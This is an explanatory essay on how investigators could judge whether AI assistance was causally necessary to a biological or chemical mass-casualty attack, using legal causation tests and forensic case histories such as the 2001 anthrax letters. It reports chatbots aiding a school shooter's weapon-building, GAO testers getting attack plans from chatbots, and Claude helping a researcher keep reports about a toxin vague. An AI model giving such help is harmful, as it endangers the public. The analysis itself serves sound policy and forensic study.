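# Attributing an AI system's causal role in a biological or chemical mass-casualty attack

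## What is being asked when an attack is attributed to AI?

In the study of biological and chemical weapons, attribution means tracing an attack to its source. *Advancing Thinking on Evidence for Biological Event Investigations* (Warmbrod, 2025) uses the word for identifying where a biological agent came from, whether that is a laboratory or the people who supported its development, storage or release. AI systems could now contribute to an attack too. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude answer technical questions for almost anyone with an account, and more specialised models design proteins. If somebody used one of these systems to prepare an attack that killed many people, prosecutors, legislators and the bereaved would want to know whether the attack would have happened without it. Attributing an attack to AI means stating what the AI contributed and how confident the investigators are,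 and it does not make the human attacker any less responsible.

Investigators can overlook AI help without which the attacker would have failed, and so leave a dangerous system as it is. They can also attribute an attack to AI when the same person would have carried it out anyway with textbooks and a search engine, in which case a company or legislature tries to close a gap that did not affect the outcome.

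### Four separate questions

The term "AI-enabled attack" conflates four questions: whether the event was deliberate, who did it, whether they used AI, and whether the AI made a difference.

It is often unclear whether an event was deliberate, because outbreaks also start in nature and through laboratory accidents, and toxic gas escapes from factories. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Tracing engineered biothreats with AI forensics* (2025) lists the 2001 anthrax letters in the United States, the 2007 foot-and-mouth outbreak in the United Kingdom and the COVID-19 pandemic as events whose origins investigators struggled to determine. Nobody doubted that the anthrax letters were sent on purpose, and the hard part was finding out who sent them, whereas people still disagree about whether the COVID-19 pandemic began in a laboratory.

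Warmbrod separated the two questions in an exercise using fictional cases. In one, a man dies after a dart hits him. Participants first judged whether someone had assassinated him with a bioweapon, then separately judged who had thrown the dart, ranking the evidence anew for each question. They often gave great weight to genetic and laboratory data, but epidemiological patterns and intelligence reports also shaped their beliefs about intent.

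Establishing whether an attacker used AI is mostly a matter of finding records, which are sometimes plentiful. In February 2026 a shooter killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped “sadistic” school shooter build 3D-printed weapons* (2026) describes repeated conversations with ChatGPT, over the eight months before the attack, about building and using firearms. Although this was not a biological or chemical attack, it shows that AI's causal role can be unclear even when the killings were deliberate and both the killer and the use of AI are known. The conversations include advice about a faulty gun part and a photograph of a part the shooter had already printed at home. Neither is enough to tell what the shooter would have done without the chatbot, or whether the eight people would be alive if it had refused to talk about guns.

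The hard question is whether the AI's help made a difference. AI help was counterfactually necessary to an attack if, with everything else unchanged, the attack would not have happened without it. Lawyers call this the but-for test. The answer depends on whether we assume the attacker would otherwise have had another AI model or only the internet, books and other people.

In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, described five cases of scientists using its models for research that could also support biological weapons development. *Anthropic Park 2*, by Wain-Hobson, reprints a remark by Marc Eloit, a virologist retired from the Institut Pasteur, who had seen none among them that "couldn't have been achieved without AI". Eloit added that AI does put such protocols within reach of more people. Both claims can be true. Attribution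 depends on whether the particular attacker would have managed the work without AI, and a trained virologist's ability to do so is only weak evidence of that.

The questions may be answered out of order. In Anthropic's cases, the use of AI came to light first and the purpose stayed unclear. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Volz of one case, "What we don't know is if the research was meant to be weaponised" (*Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*). Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar whom Wain-Hobson also quotes, thought it impossible to determine what relationship, if any, the research had to a state weapons programme. The only answer that strictly follows from another is that AI help made no difference if the attacker never used AI, directly or through a helper.

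### The systems and the traces they leave

Two broad kinds of AI come up in this field: large language models and biological design tools. Large language models, which power chatbots, are trained on enormous amounts of text and answer in text. A language model that can also operate software and carry out a long task by itself is called an agent. Biological design tools are trained on biological data, such as protein or genome sequences. RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026) describes these tools as producing DNA and RNA sequences instead of text. Other design tools predict the shape of a protein or the effect of a mutation.

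A chatbot can explain a procedure to someone who barely knows what to ask, but a design tool is of little use to someone who cannot prepare its inputs or read its results. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* describes how its writer, who has a doctorate in neuroscience, looked up a familiar protein in the database of AlphaFold, a structure-prediction tool, and got lost in the output. AI agents are lowering this barrier because they can run the specialised tool for the user and explain the result in ordinary language. Investigators who find evidence of a design tool on a seized laptop can therefore no longer infer that its user was an expert.

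The evidence that exists depends largely on where the model ran. A hosted model runs on a company's servers, and people reach it through an app or an API, which lets other software send it requests. The company can therefore keep a provider log of prompts and answers, account details, and any flags raised by its safety systems. But it may not know who is behind an account. OpenAI had closed one of the Tumbler Ridge shooter's accounts months before the attack, but according to Mother Jones it found a second account only after the shooter's name was known.

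Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters and run the model on their own machine, where its developer can't see how it is used. Investigators then have to rely on device artefacts, which are the files, database entries or remnants in memory that software leaves on a computer or phone. According to Transformer, most biological design tools are open-source, so often no company has a record of how the tools most directly concerned with biology were used.

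A last term, uplift, is the increase in a person's or group's chance of succeeding at a task when they have AI, compared with when they don't. Researchers usually measure it by giving a chatbot to some volunteers and only the internet to others. Anthropic's threat reports use the word more loosely, for how much more harm an actor caused with AI than they would have without it. Both uses compare what happens with AI to what happens without it, but investigators of a real attack can observe only one of the two.

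### Where help could matter

An attack with a biological or chemical agent requires a series of tasks, and help with any of them might decide the outcome. The attacker has to choose an agent, acquire materials and equipment, produce enough of the agent, deliver it to people, and keep the effort hidden until the attack.

AI can assist with choosing and planning because much of that work is reading. Harvard's Belfer Center considers lower barriers the most immediate misuse risk, since language models and open-source biological tools can help people search the literature, reason through protocols and troubleshoot. For acquisition, a chatbot can suggest where to look for physical ingredients but cannot supply them. *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, published in War on the Rocks, points out that AI will not let anyone manufacture a virus without access to the biology supply chain. Purchases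 also leave their own records, independent of AI.

Production calls for hands-on skill, including what biologists call tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and written instructions convey poorly, such as how to handle a very small volume without contaminating it or what to try when a routine reaction fails for no visible reason. How far AI makes up for a lack of this knowledge is unsettled. In 2025 SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, published a test of laboratory troubleshooting in virology, and OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of the expert virologists who took it. But when the non-profit Active Site put 153 novices in a real laboratory, some with a mid-2025 chatbot and some with only the internet, between 5% and 7% of each group completed the three core tasks, and the chatbot did not help significantly. Transformer, which reports both results, adds that the novices often named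 YouTube as their most helpful resource.

Tacit knowledge may not be the whole explanation. SecureBio and RAND later read the participants' transcripts and found that the chatbots frequently gave incorrect advice, according to a summary in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. Better models can fix that. Anthropic considers its 2025 models to have been well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research, but says it can no longer give that assurance about its current models. Investigators therefore can't rely on a trial of 2025 models to judge AI's role in an attack in late 2026.

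Some attackers have succeeded at every other step but failed at delivery. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo made sarin, a nerve agent, and released it on the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing fourteen people. The release was far cruder than the one the cult had planned, which might have killed hundreds or more. Nobody can say with much confidence whether a modern chatbot would have enabled the cult to carry out its original plan, partly because most evaluations of AI and bioweapons test the laboratory steps. Jasper Götting of SecureBio told Transformer that the operational side is less well understood.

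Help with concealment can be mundane. One researcher in Anthropic's cases wrote quarterly progress reports with Claude and told it to keep the descriptions of a toxin and of viral proteins vague. Claude gave the researcher no scientific skill, so an investigator who looked only for laboratory advice would miss this help.

### What has happened so far

As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly established that a completed biological or chemical mass-casualty attack depended on help from AI. Transformer wrote early in the year that AI-enabled bioattacks had not happened yet. In September, Guerra's *Newly created viruses are a warning* (2026) still treated them as a danger to prepare for. Anthropic published its five cases the same month, but did not assert that the scientists intended harm or treat the cases as evidence that biological threats uplifted by Claude were imminent. In October,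 Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* found no public evidence that an AI agent had independently started a bioweapons project or released a pathogen. These sources deal mainly with biology, but no chemical case is publicly known either.

Many cases fall short of that. Attackers have used chatbots to prepare conventional violence. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, cites the explosion of a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas in January 2025 and an attack at a Finnish school that May. Other users have asked chatbots how to make poisons and biological weapons. OpenAI banned some of them without telling the authorities, according to Mediafax's *WSJ*, a Romanian account of Wall Street Journal reporting. Several companies' chatbots have received such requests, and people familiar with the requests could not tell whether they came from real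 plotters or from people testing the software.

It is debatable how reassuring the absence of a known case should be. Biological attacks have always been rare, with fewer than a couple of dozen in all of history, Steph Batalis of Georgetown University told Transformer. A few years of capable chatbots without one is therefore weak evidence about what AI changes. A case might also have gone unrecognised. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a privately funded panel of former American policymakers, concluded in a study listed by Homeland Security Newswire that the United States is still not fully ready to determine who is responsible for the next biological attack. If investigators cannot identify the attacker, they are unlikely to find out whether the attacker used a chatbot.

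### Who wants the answer

Governments want attribution partly for deterrence, since people may hold back from an attack if they expect to be identified. George (2023), in *Challenges and Opportunities to Investigating the Origins of Pandemics*, told Congress that the United States had no plan or apparatus for determining how and why biological events begin. A security agency also has a more urgent reason to ask about AI, because a model that helped one attacker may be helping another. A strong suspicion is enough for that purpose. Anthropic, for example, banned the accounts in its five cases without knowing what the research was for.

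Legislators want to know whether to regulate. Nextgov's *Lawmaker calls for GAO review of threat actors weaponizing AI* (2026) reports that August Pfluger, a Republican congressman from Texas, asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, to review malicious uses of AI. In his letter, he called the challenges "not well understood". Carey's *GAO* (2026), an article for fire and ambulance crews, reports that by November GAO testers had obtained plans for mass-casualty and power-grid attacks from four major chatbots, and a senator was planning a January hearing. A legislature can act on a general risk without proof about any single attack, but one well-documented case would still strongly influence the debate, which is a reason to attribute it correctly.

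AI companies have the most direct stake in whether their systems are found to have made a difference to an attack. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic responded to worrying test results in April by saying that the chatbots' answers reflect public information and do not enable real-world harm. After an attack, a company would naturally defend itself with the same argument, and it would also hold many of the records needed to check that argument.

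Whether a prosecutor needs to establish what the AI contributed depends largely on who the defendant is. A case against the attacker may never require it, because the crime is still murder if a chatbot helped. The AI's contribution becomes central when the company is the target. Florida's attorney general expanded an investigation of OpenAI after a shooting at Florida State University whose suspected gunman had allegedly discussed his plans with ChatGPT, according to an article carried by the House Homeland Security Committee.

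Victims who sue may face the question of whether the AI made a difference even when a criminal case has collapsed. In *Gates v. OpenAI*, filed in California in November 2026, a man alleges that ChatGPT helped his wife plan to poison him. Hindustan Times' *Wife used ChatGPT to try and poison husband* reports that prosecutors in North Carolina had charged her with attempted murder and then dropped the case for insufficient evidence. In a civil court, the husband ordinarily has to show only that his claim is more likely true than not, instead of proving it beyond reasonable doubt, but he has to connect his injuries to the chatbot as well as to his wife.

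## When does AI help count as necessary to an attack?

Before investigators can apply the but-for test, they have to choose a baseline, which is what the attacker would have had in place of the AI. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* illustrates the problem with a defendant who destroys a ship's life preserver before a sailor falls overboard and drowns. We should imagine that the defendant didn't destroy it, but the answer to the but-for question depends on whether we also imagine that it stayed on deck or that heavy seas carried it off.

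### One attack and three baselines

Suppose a man without scientific training decides to make a toxic chemical and release it in a crowded building. A cousin who is a chemist, unaware of his purpose, helps him understand some textbooks and then breaks off contact. He works alone for four months, using the books and websites, but one step keeps failing. He describes the failure to a chatbot, Model A, which identifies his mistake. Six weeks later he carries out the attack and thirty people die. He also had an account with a rival company's chatbot, Model B, and investigators establish that it would have answered the question just as well.

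AI as a whole can be necessary to an attack even when the particular model the attacker used was not. If Model A had refused, the man would almost certainly have asked Model B, so Model A was not necessary. Without any AI model, he would have had only books, the internet and the people he knew. He had already spent four months with those resources, and his cousin had stopped answering him. He would probably have gone on failing or given up, so AI was necessary.

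We can also take away human advisers. The attack fails again, because the man would not have understood the textbooks without his cousin, but this tests whether expert help in general was necessary, not whether AI was. The two questions have different answers if we suppose that the cousin was still in touch and could have spotted the mistake. Without AI, the man would have asked the cousin, and the attack would have gone ahead.

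| What the attacker loses | If the cousin has broken off contact | If the cousin still answers |
|---|---|---|
| Model A only | Attack happens | Attack happens |
| All AI | Attack fails | Attack happens |
| All AI and all human advisers | Attack fails | Attack fails |

Imagining the attacker without more sources of help makes it easier to conclude that the attacker needed that help, but it tells us less about any one product. A finding that AI was "necessary" is therefore hard to interpret until the investigators state their baseline, meaning the help they assume the attacker would still have had. The right baseline depends on how the finding will be used. A court hearing a claim against Model A's developer needs to know whether the attack could have succeeded without Model A. A legislature deciding whether to make all chatbots refuse such questions needs to consider the attack without help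 from any of them, because its rule would have applied to Model B too. Researchers often compare AI with the internet alone. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "marginal risk" for the risk that AI adds to that of existing tools.

Even "without Model A" is ambiguous, because it could mean that Model A never existed or that it existed and refused this one question. Lawyers often isolate the wrongful aspect of someone's conduct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a speeding train that reaches a spot just as a tree falls there. The wrongful aspect is the speeding, which arguably was not necessary to the accident, because the train would also have missed the tree by going even faster. The equivalent for a chatbot is to compare answering the dangerous question with refusing it, while leaving all its harmless help in place.

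### If another chatbot would have answered

This is a case of overdetermination because Model B was also available and could have given sufficient help. *Causation* (Wright and Puppe, 2016) distinguishes two forms of overdetermination. If two fires merge and burn down a house that either could have burned down alone, the causes are duplicative. If one fire burns the house down before the other arrives, it pre-empts the other. The invented case is one of pre-emption because the man never asked Model B. If he had asked both chatbots and received the same correct answer, the causes would have been duplicative.

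In both forms, the but-for test implies that neither fire caused the loss of the house, because neither was necessary. Courts generally reject that conclusion. Two AI companies could likewise each argue that its chatbot was unnecessary because the other's would have sufficed. Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026), in *HANSARD*, describe the same problem in groups of AI agents that work together, where responsibility can be so widely shared that no agent passes the but-for test. They propose taking the fall in the probability of harm when all the agents are removed together, subtracting the sum of the falls when each agent is removed alone, and dividing the result by the first figure. If two chatbots would each have sufficed, removing both prevents the harm and removing either one changes nothing, so the result is (1 − 0)/1 = 1, the highest possible value. They obtain such figures by re-running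 recorded AI agents, which nobody can do with a human attacker.

#### The NESS test

The best-known legal solution is the NESS ("necessary element of a sufficient set") test. Under this test, an event is a cause if it belongs to a set of conditions that actually occurred and were together enough for the outcome, and the rest of the set would not have been enough without it. H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré published the underlying idea in 1959, and Wright developed and named the test in *Causation in Tort Law* (1985). Fumerton and Kress report in *Causation and the Law* (2001) that most scholars consider Wright's version an improvement.

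In the invented case, the sufficient set includes the man's materials and equipment, what he had learned from the books, and Model A's diagnosis. His four months of failure suggest that the rest was not enough without the diagnosis, so Model A's answer was a cause. Model B was not a cause because it gave no answer. If the man had asked both models, each answer would have completed its own sufficient set, and both would have been causes.

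The difficulty lies in the word "sufficient". *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) discusses a story in which Claire poisons Pamela's tea and Pamela drinks it, but David shoots her dead before the poison works. The poisoning and the drinking look sufficient for Pamela's death, which would make Claire a cause of a death that David brought about. Wright answers that the set of conditions must also include Pamela being alive when the poison takes effect. Halpern objects that she dies whether or not that condition holds, so adding it does not make the set any more sufficient. Wright and Puppe maintain that a set counts as sufficient only if the causal process was actually completed, and the poison never completed its process. On that view, an investigator has to know how the death came about before applying the test. *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (2020) defends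 a more formal version of the test, built from equations that describe what depends on what.

The test can also count too many contributions as causes. Suppose a motion needs two votes to pass, and one member casts two votes for it while another casts one. Wright counts the single vote as a cause, because that vote and just one of the other member's votes would be enough to pass the motion. Puppe, his co-author, disagrees. On Wright's view, a chatbot that gave an attacker a small part of what they already had in full could be a cause of the attack, and its developer would need a separate legal rule about trivial contributions to escape liability.

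#### Actual causation

Computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl define causation with equations. For the invented case, let A be 1 if Model A gives the correct diagnosis and 0 if it does not. Let B be the same for Model B, and let S be 1 if the failing step succeeds. The man asks Model B only if Model A does not help, so B = 1 − A. Either answer is enough, so S = max(A, B), the larger of the two. The actual values are A = 1, B = 0 and S = 1. If we set A to 0, B becomes 1 and S remains 1, so Model A fails the but-for test.

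*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) lets us hold other variables at their actual values while we change the suspected cause. If we hold B at 0 and set A to 0, S falls to 0. Model A's answer was therefore an actual cause of the step's success, even though it was not necessary.

The result is less satisfying if the man asked both chatbots. A and B are then both 1, and changing A while holding B at 1 makes no difference. Only the two answers together are a cause under this definition, and Halpern calls each one part of a cause. Halpern and Pearl (2008), in *Causes and Explanations*, apply an earlier version of the definition to two arsonists whose matches could each have burned down a forest. That version makes each match a cause in its own right. Halpern admits he knows no convincing way to show that any one definition is right.

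The verdict also depends on which facts the investigator includes in the equations. In Halpern and Pearl's best-known example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's gets there first. If the equations include only who threw, both throws count as causes. To identify Suzy's throw alone as the cause, the investigator has to include whose rock hit the bottle. Similarly, to show which of two gunmen killed someone, a prosecutor needs a fact that would have been different if the other had done it, such as which side the bullet entered. If an attacker consulted two chatbots, an error in his notes that only one of them made might be such a fact.

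Causation in this sense is all or nothing, but Halpern also describes a way to grade responsibility. An event's degree of responsibility is 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on it. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, five votes have to change before any single remaining vote is decisive, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If an attacker got the same answer from five chatbots, each chatbot's degree of responsibility would be 1/5. A company's responsibility would therefore shrink with every equally careless competitor, which is perverse if the aim is to encourage care. Halpern calls the measure naive and considers several alternatives.

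#### The substantial-factor test

American lawyers have also used a less formal test, which asks whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in producing the harm. It appeared in the first two Restatements of Torts, the American Law Institute's summaries of the law on civil wrongs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the test circular and vague, and argues that it copes with the two fires mainly by letting people follow their intuitions. Given forty pages of conversation with a chatbot, one jury might find the help substantial, while another might dismiss it because only one sentence solved a problem. Wright and Puppe object that the word "substantial" confuses whether something contributed to a harm with whether someone should be held responsible for it. The Institute's third Restatement, published in 2010, treats factual causation and the scope of liability as separate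 issues.

Investigators can avoid some of this confusion by reporting causation and necessity separately. Model A's answer was a cause of the hypothetical attack under both the NESS test and Halpern's definition, but blocking Model A alone would not have saved anyone. Causation may matter more for assigning blame, but regulators need to know whether the AI's help was necessary.

### Help that changed the attack

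Suppose the man would eventually have found his mistake without AI, and would have attacked in December instead of August. Halpern and Pearl discuss a forest where heavy rain in April prevents a fire in May, but lightning starts one in June. Without the rain there would have been no June fire, but it seems wrong to say that the rain caused the forest to burn. They conclude that the rain caused the fire to happen in June rather than May, but did not cause there to be a fire. In the same way, AI caused the man's attack to happen in August rather than December.

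The timing of an attack matters more than that of a forest fire, because it affects who dies. Most of the thirty people in the building in August would probably have been somewhere else in December. AI was necessary to their deaths, even if an attack would have happened without it. Four more months would also have given the police time to notice the man, or him time to lose interest. Anyone who says the attack would have happened later anyway is predicting that neither would have occurred.

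If the outcome is described in enough detail, almost anything becomes necessary to it. Wright and Puppe point out that one could turn a victim's hat into a cause of the injury by including the hat in the description. The commentary to the Model Penal Code, a template for American criminal statutes, creates this risk when it recommends asking whether the harm would have occurred exactly as it did. Investigators should therefore decide before they look for causes whether they are explaining an attack, an attack in August or an attack that killed more than ten people.

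Which outcome is being explained matters most when AI made an attack deadlier. If an attacker would have killed four people without AI but killed thirty with it, AI was necessary for the mass casualties and the twenty-six additional deaths, but not for the attack itself. It may be impossible to say which victims would have survived without AI.

Investigators will often be able to show only that AI improved the attacker's chances, perhaps from one in five to three in five. Experiments can help them use such figures to estimate how likely it is that the help was necessary, but not to establish it with certainty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, courts facing such uncertainty sometimes in effect ask whether the harm would have been less likely without the act. Even slight help passes that test, so a useful finding also has to include an estimate of how much the chances rose.

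#### Encouragement

AI could be necessary without providing any technical help. Suppose the man already knew everything he needed but doubted himself, and Model A assured him that his plan was realistic. If he would otherwise have abandoned it, and nobody else would have reassured him, the attack depended on the AI. Scientists who reviewed the conversation for dangerous information would find nothing he didn't already know.

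It is easier to show that encouragement contributed to a decision than that it was necessary. Wright argues in *Causation* that information contributed if the person considered it and it counted in favour of what they decided. By that standard, a note in which the man cites the chatbot's reassurance as a reason to go ahead would be good evidence that the reassurance contributed, but not that he would have stopped without it.

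Encouragement may also affect legal responsibility. Someone who deliberately commits a crime often breaks the legal chain between an earlier contributor and the harm, which would protect an AI company even if its model was necessary to the attack. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists, among other conditions for this, that the criminal's motive did not come from the earlier contributor. That condition would be harder to meet if a chatbot helped persuade someone to attack than if it explained a laboratory technique.

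#### Wrong advice

AI can also hinder an attacker. In the laboratory trial with novices, chatbots frequently gave incorrect advice. Suppose Model A first gives the man a wrong answer that delays him by three weeks, so he attacks on a day when the building is unusually full. Some of the victims would have lived if the first answer had been right, so the wrong answer passes the but-for test for their deaths. But at the time Model A gave it, the wrong answer did not make a successful attack more likely. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, English and American law does not treat an act as the cause of a harm if the act did not make the harm more likely, even if the harm would not have happened without it.

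The same conversation may contain advice that helps an attacker and advice that sets them back. To assess the AI's overall effect, investigators have to ask what would have happened without the whole conversation, including the bad advice. To assess whether the chatbot should have refused a particular question, they ask what would have happened without that answer alone. The results can differ. For example, a chatbot might waste two months of an attacker's time and then solve a problem that its own bad advice created. That answer was by then necessary to the attack, yet without the chatbot the attack might have happened sooner.

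### The public-information defence

AI companies sometimes argue that a model made no difference because it only repeated public information. Peppin and colleagues quote a similar conclusion about language models in general from the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, a body created by the US Congress. The commission said in January 2024 that the models did not significantly increase the risk of someone creating a bioweapon, because they provided no information beyond what was on the internet. Peppin and colleagues also cite a RAND experiment in which 45 participants planned biological attacks. Plans from teams with a language model and the internet did not score significantly higher than plans from teams with the internet alone.

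This evidence is about the models of 2023 and early 2024, and about planning on paper. Even if a current experiment had the same result, a particular attacker might have depended on AI when most of the participants did not.

A more basic problem is that public information can be useless to a particular person. Without the chatbot, the attacker would have had to know what to look for, recognise the right source among wrong ones, understand it and combine it with what he already knew. Suppose one of the man's textbooks explained why his step had failed, but he read the page without recognising his own mistake because it used terms he didn't know. Model A's answer contained only information that was already on his shelf, but he still would have failed without AI because he had not connected that information to his particular problem.

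The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case about a drowned crewman, *New York Central v. Grimstad*, that raises the same issue. A life preserver on board would not necessarily have saved him, because someone would still have had to think of using it, throw it in time and get it within his reach. Similarly, the presence of a fact on the internet does not settle whether an attacker would have found and used it without AI.

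The defence that an attacker could have managed without AI is much stronger for trained scientists than for novices. A chemist who asks a chatbot for a figure found in standard handbooks could easily have looked it up. Eloit makes a similar argument about Anthropic's five cases, remarking that scientists could have done the work without AI, and this is plausible because the people involved were scientists. For a novice, a company would need evidence that this particular person could have managed alone, such as earlier successful work or notes that already contained the answer.

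It also matters legally whether the attacker's alternative was a library or a rival chatbot. Wright and Puppe describe a limit on liability when the injury would almost certainly have happened anyway because of something for which nobody is legally responsible. A textbook would usually fit that description, but another company's negligent chatbot might not. A company might therefore do better to argue that the attacker would have found the answer in a book than that a competitor would have supplied it. Showing that the book existed would not be enough, because the company would have to show that the attacker would almost certainly have found the answer there.

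Conversely, an attacker may have used AI without it making a difference. People ask chatbots about things they already know, to check them or to save time, and they ignore some of the answers. As chatbots become an ordinary way to look things up, more attackers will have used one, whether or not they needed it. If the man had written the correct explanation in his notebook a week before he asked Model A, the chatbot's answer would have given him no technical help, even if it looked alarming in the company's records.

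## What can the physical evidence reveal about AI assistance?

After a biological or chemical attack, investigators collect samples of the agent from victims, surfaces and containers. Laboratories can usually identify the agent and can sometimes tell where it came from or how it was made. AI assistance is much harder to detect this way, because correct instructions produce the same material whether they come from a chatbot or a textbook.

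Microbial forensics uses laboratory tests to identify a microbe involved in a crime and trace it to a source. Scientists first identify the species and the strain, which is a lineage within the species. They then compare its genome with those in reference collections, looking for small differences that only some samples share. Leftover growth medium, trace elements and radioactive carbon may also help show how and when somebody prepared the material.

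A microbe's genome can identify its relatives without explaining how it got where it was found. *The genome sequence of Bacillus anthracis strain "Bundesheer"* (Mayerhofer-Rochel, Plicka and colleagues, 2026) describes anthrax bacteria from a postal sack at the US embassy in Vienna in 2001. The bacteria are highly similar to the ancestor of the Ames strain, which someone was mailing in the United States that autumn, but the similarity alone doesn't explain how they got into the sack.

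### The anthrax letters

In September and October 2001, somebody posted at least five letters containing anthrax spores to two US senators and to news organisations in New York and Florida. Twenty-two people developed anthrax and five died. Doctors mistook some of the early skin infections for spider bites, and identified the attack only after it had begun.

Investigators quickly identified the strain used in the 2001 anthrax attacks. *Molecular Subtyping of Bacillus anthracis and the 2001 Bioterrorism-Associated Anthrax Outbreak* (Hoffmaster, Fitzgerald and colleagues, 2002) compared 135 samples of bacteria from the outbreak by measuring repeated stretches of DNA at several points in the genome. All 135 matched the Ames strain. The match did not identify a laboratory, because Ames was a popular research strain. Scientists had isolated it from a dead cow in Texas in 1981 and shipped it to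 USAMRIID, the US Army's infectious disease institute in Maryland, which shared it with others. According to the Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010), fifteen American and three foreign laboratories held it at the time of the attacks.

A chance observation led to a way to tell one Ames culture from another. When a technician let spores from the letters grow for longer than usual, a small percentage of the colonies differed in colour, texture or growth pattern. If mutations were responsible, the mixture of mutants might identify the batch. The tests needed to check this did not exist for anthrax in 2001, and one expert later called the idea "Star Wars stuff". The FBI's contractors spent years sequencing the odd colonies and developing tests for four of the mutations.

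Meanwhile, the FBI obtained 1,070 samples of Ames cultures from the laboratories it knew had them. Of the 1,059 samples still viable, eight contained all four mutations. By early 2007, investigators had used submission records to trace all eight to a single flask at USAMRIID, labelled RMR-1029. Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the institute, had created and maintained its contents.

Other people had access to the flask, and Ivins had sent some of the material to two other laboratories. To identify the sender, the FBI checked alibis, searched computers and read laboratory notebooks. It found that Ivins had been alone in the laboratory late at night just before both sets of letters were posted. This was unusual for him, and he could not convincingly explain it. He died in July 2008, before prosecutors charged him. In February 2010 the Justice Department closed the case, concluding that Ivins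 had sent the letters and acted alone.

The investigation took more than 600,000 investigator hours, over 10,000 interviews and the help of 29 outside laboratories. The genetic work also cleared people, including Steven Hatfill, a former USAMRIID researcher who had been a publicly known suspect since 2002. He had never had access to the rooms where the institute kept the flask.

#### The scientific review

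In 2008 the FBI asked the National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, to review the science. The council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011) concluded that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. The genetic results were consistent with an origin in the flask RMR-1029 but did not prove it. The same mutations might have arisen independently in another culture, a possibility the FBI had not rigorously explored. Imprecise instructions to laboratories and the past sharing and mixing of some stocks also weakened the FBI's sample collection. Even if the spores descended from the flask, somebody must have grown and purified more of them afterwards, and the evidence could not establish where.

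The panel did not say that the FBI had the wrong man. The Associated Press (2011) reported that its chair, Alice Gast, called the science "consistent with their conclusions but not as definitive as stated". The FBI replied that it had also relied on traditional detective work.

Three years later, GAO's *Anthrax* (2014) found that the bureau had not included measures of uncertainty when it interpreted the genetic evidence. One of the tests missed the mutation in 43% of the samples that contained it, according to Scientific American's *FBI's 2001 Anthrax Attack Probe Was Seriously Flawed*. A negative result from that test is therefore a poor reason to rule out a laboratory. PBS's *New Report Casts Doubt on FBI Anthrax Investigation* reports that an FBI team recommended experiments in 2007 to check whether the mutations might occur outside Ivins's flask, but nobody carried them out.

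Some of these problems were specific to that period. Whole-genome sequencing is now routine, and GAO reports that the FBI has since created a senior statistician position. But better sequencing would mainly improve the match between the letters and the flask, and even a perfect match would be evidence only about the material and its origin.

#### Skill and its source

The review's most important finding for questions about AI is that there was no scientific basis for estimating the skill required to prepare the spores. The Justice Department had argued from their purity and concentration that the sender "must have possessed significant technical skill". The National Research Council also found no scientific basis for estimating the time required, which could have been anything from a few days to several months.

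Experts had already misread one apparent sign of sophistication. An early examination detected silicon in the powder, and some people took this to mean that the maker had added something to help it spread. Later imaging showed the silicon was inside the spores, where it could have accumulated naturally. The panel agreed there was no evidence of a deliberate additive, although nobody had fully explained the silicon measurements from one letter.

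If a similar powder turned up today and the suspect had never studied microbiology, the powder alone could not show that he had used AI. To infer AI use from his lack of training, investigators would need a reliable estimate of how much skill the powder required, which the panel could not provide even after years of laboratory work on the letters. They would also need a reason to think that he got the skill from a chatbot and not from a course, a friend or long practice, and the powder contains no information about where he learned it.

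The source of the material can still make AI help more or less plausible. If spores come from a secure laboratory, the likely suspects are trained people who worked there, and they are less likely to have needed AI for the laboratory work. The physical evidence narrows down the suspects, and investigators can then examine their abilities separately.

### Chemical forensics

Chemists can trace a chemical weapon in a similar way. A manufactured chemical usually contains small amounts of other substances, such as impurities from the ingredients and by-products of the reactions. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty banning these weapons, calls these substances "distinctive signatures". They can indicate the production route, and GAO's *Tracing the Source of Chemical Weapons* notes that impurities may also indicate the geographic origin of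 the starting material. If samples from two places share an unusual combination of impurities, they may well have come from the same batch.

In Syria, for example, aircraft dropped sarin on or near the town of Ltamenah on 24 and 30 March 2017, affecting at least 16 people in the first attack and at least 60 in the second. According to the OPCW's *IIT Coordinator's Remarks on the First Report* (2020), specialist laboratories found that this sarin was made using the same production routes, precursors (the chemicals that react to form sarin) and raw materials as the sarin in the Syrian government's stockpile. Investigators knew of no other state or group that had made sarin of this type.

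The investigators combined the chemistry with other evidence. Metal fragments most likely came from a type of bomb that only Syria produced, and witnesses and flight data placed a Syrian air force jet in the area at the right times. For the chlorine attack, the summary cites the cylinder, the helicopter's flight path, environmental samples and the victims' symptoms, but no match between the chlorine and a stockpile. The investigators also considered whether somebody had staged the attacks or a rogue unit had carried them out, and found no support for either. They concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe that members of the Syrian air force were responsible, but could not establish who had given the orders.

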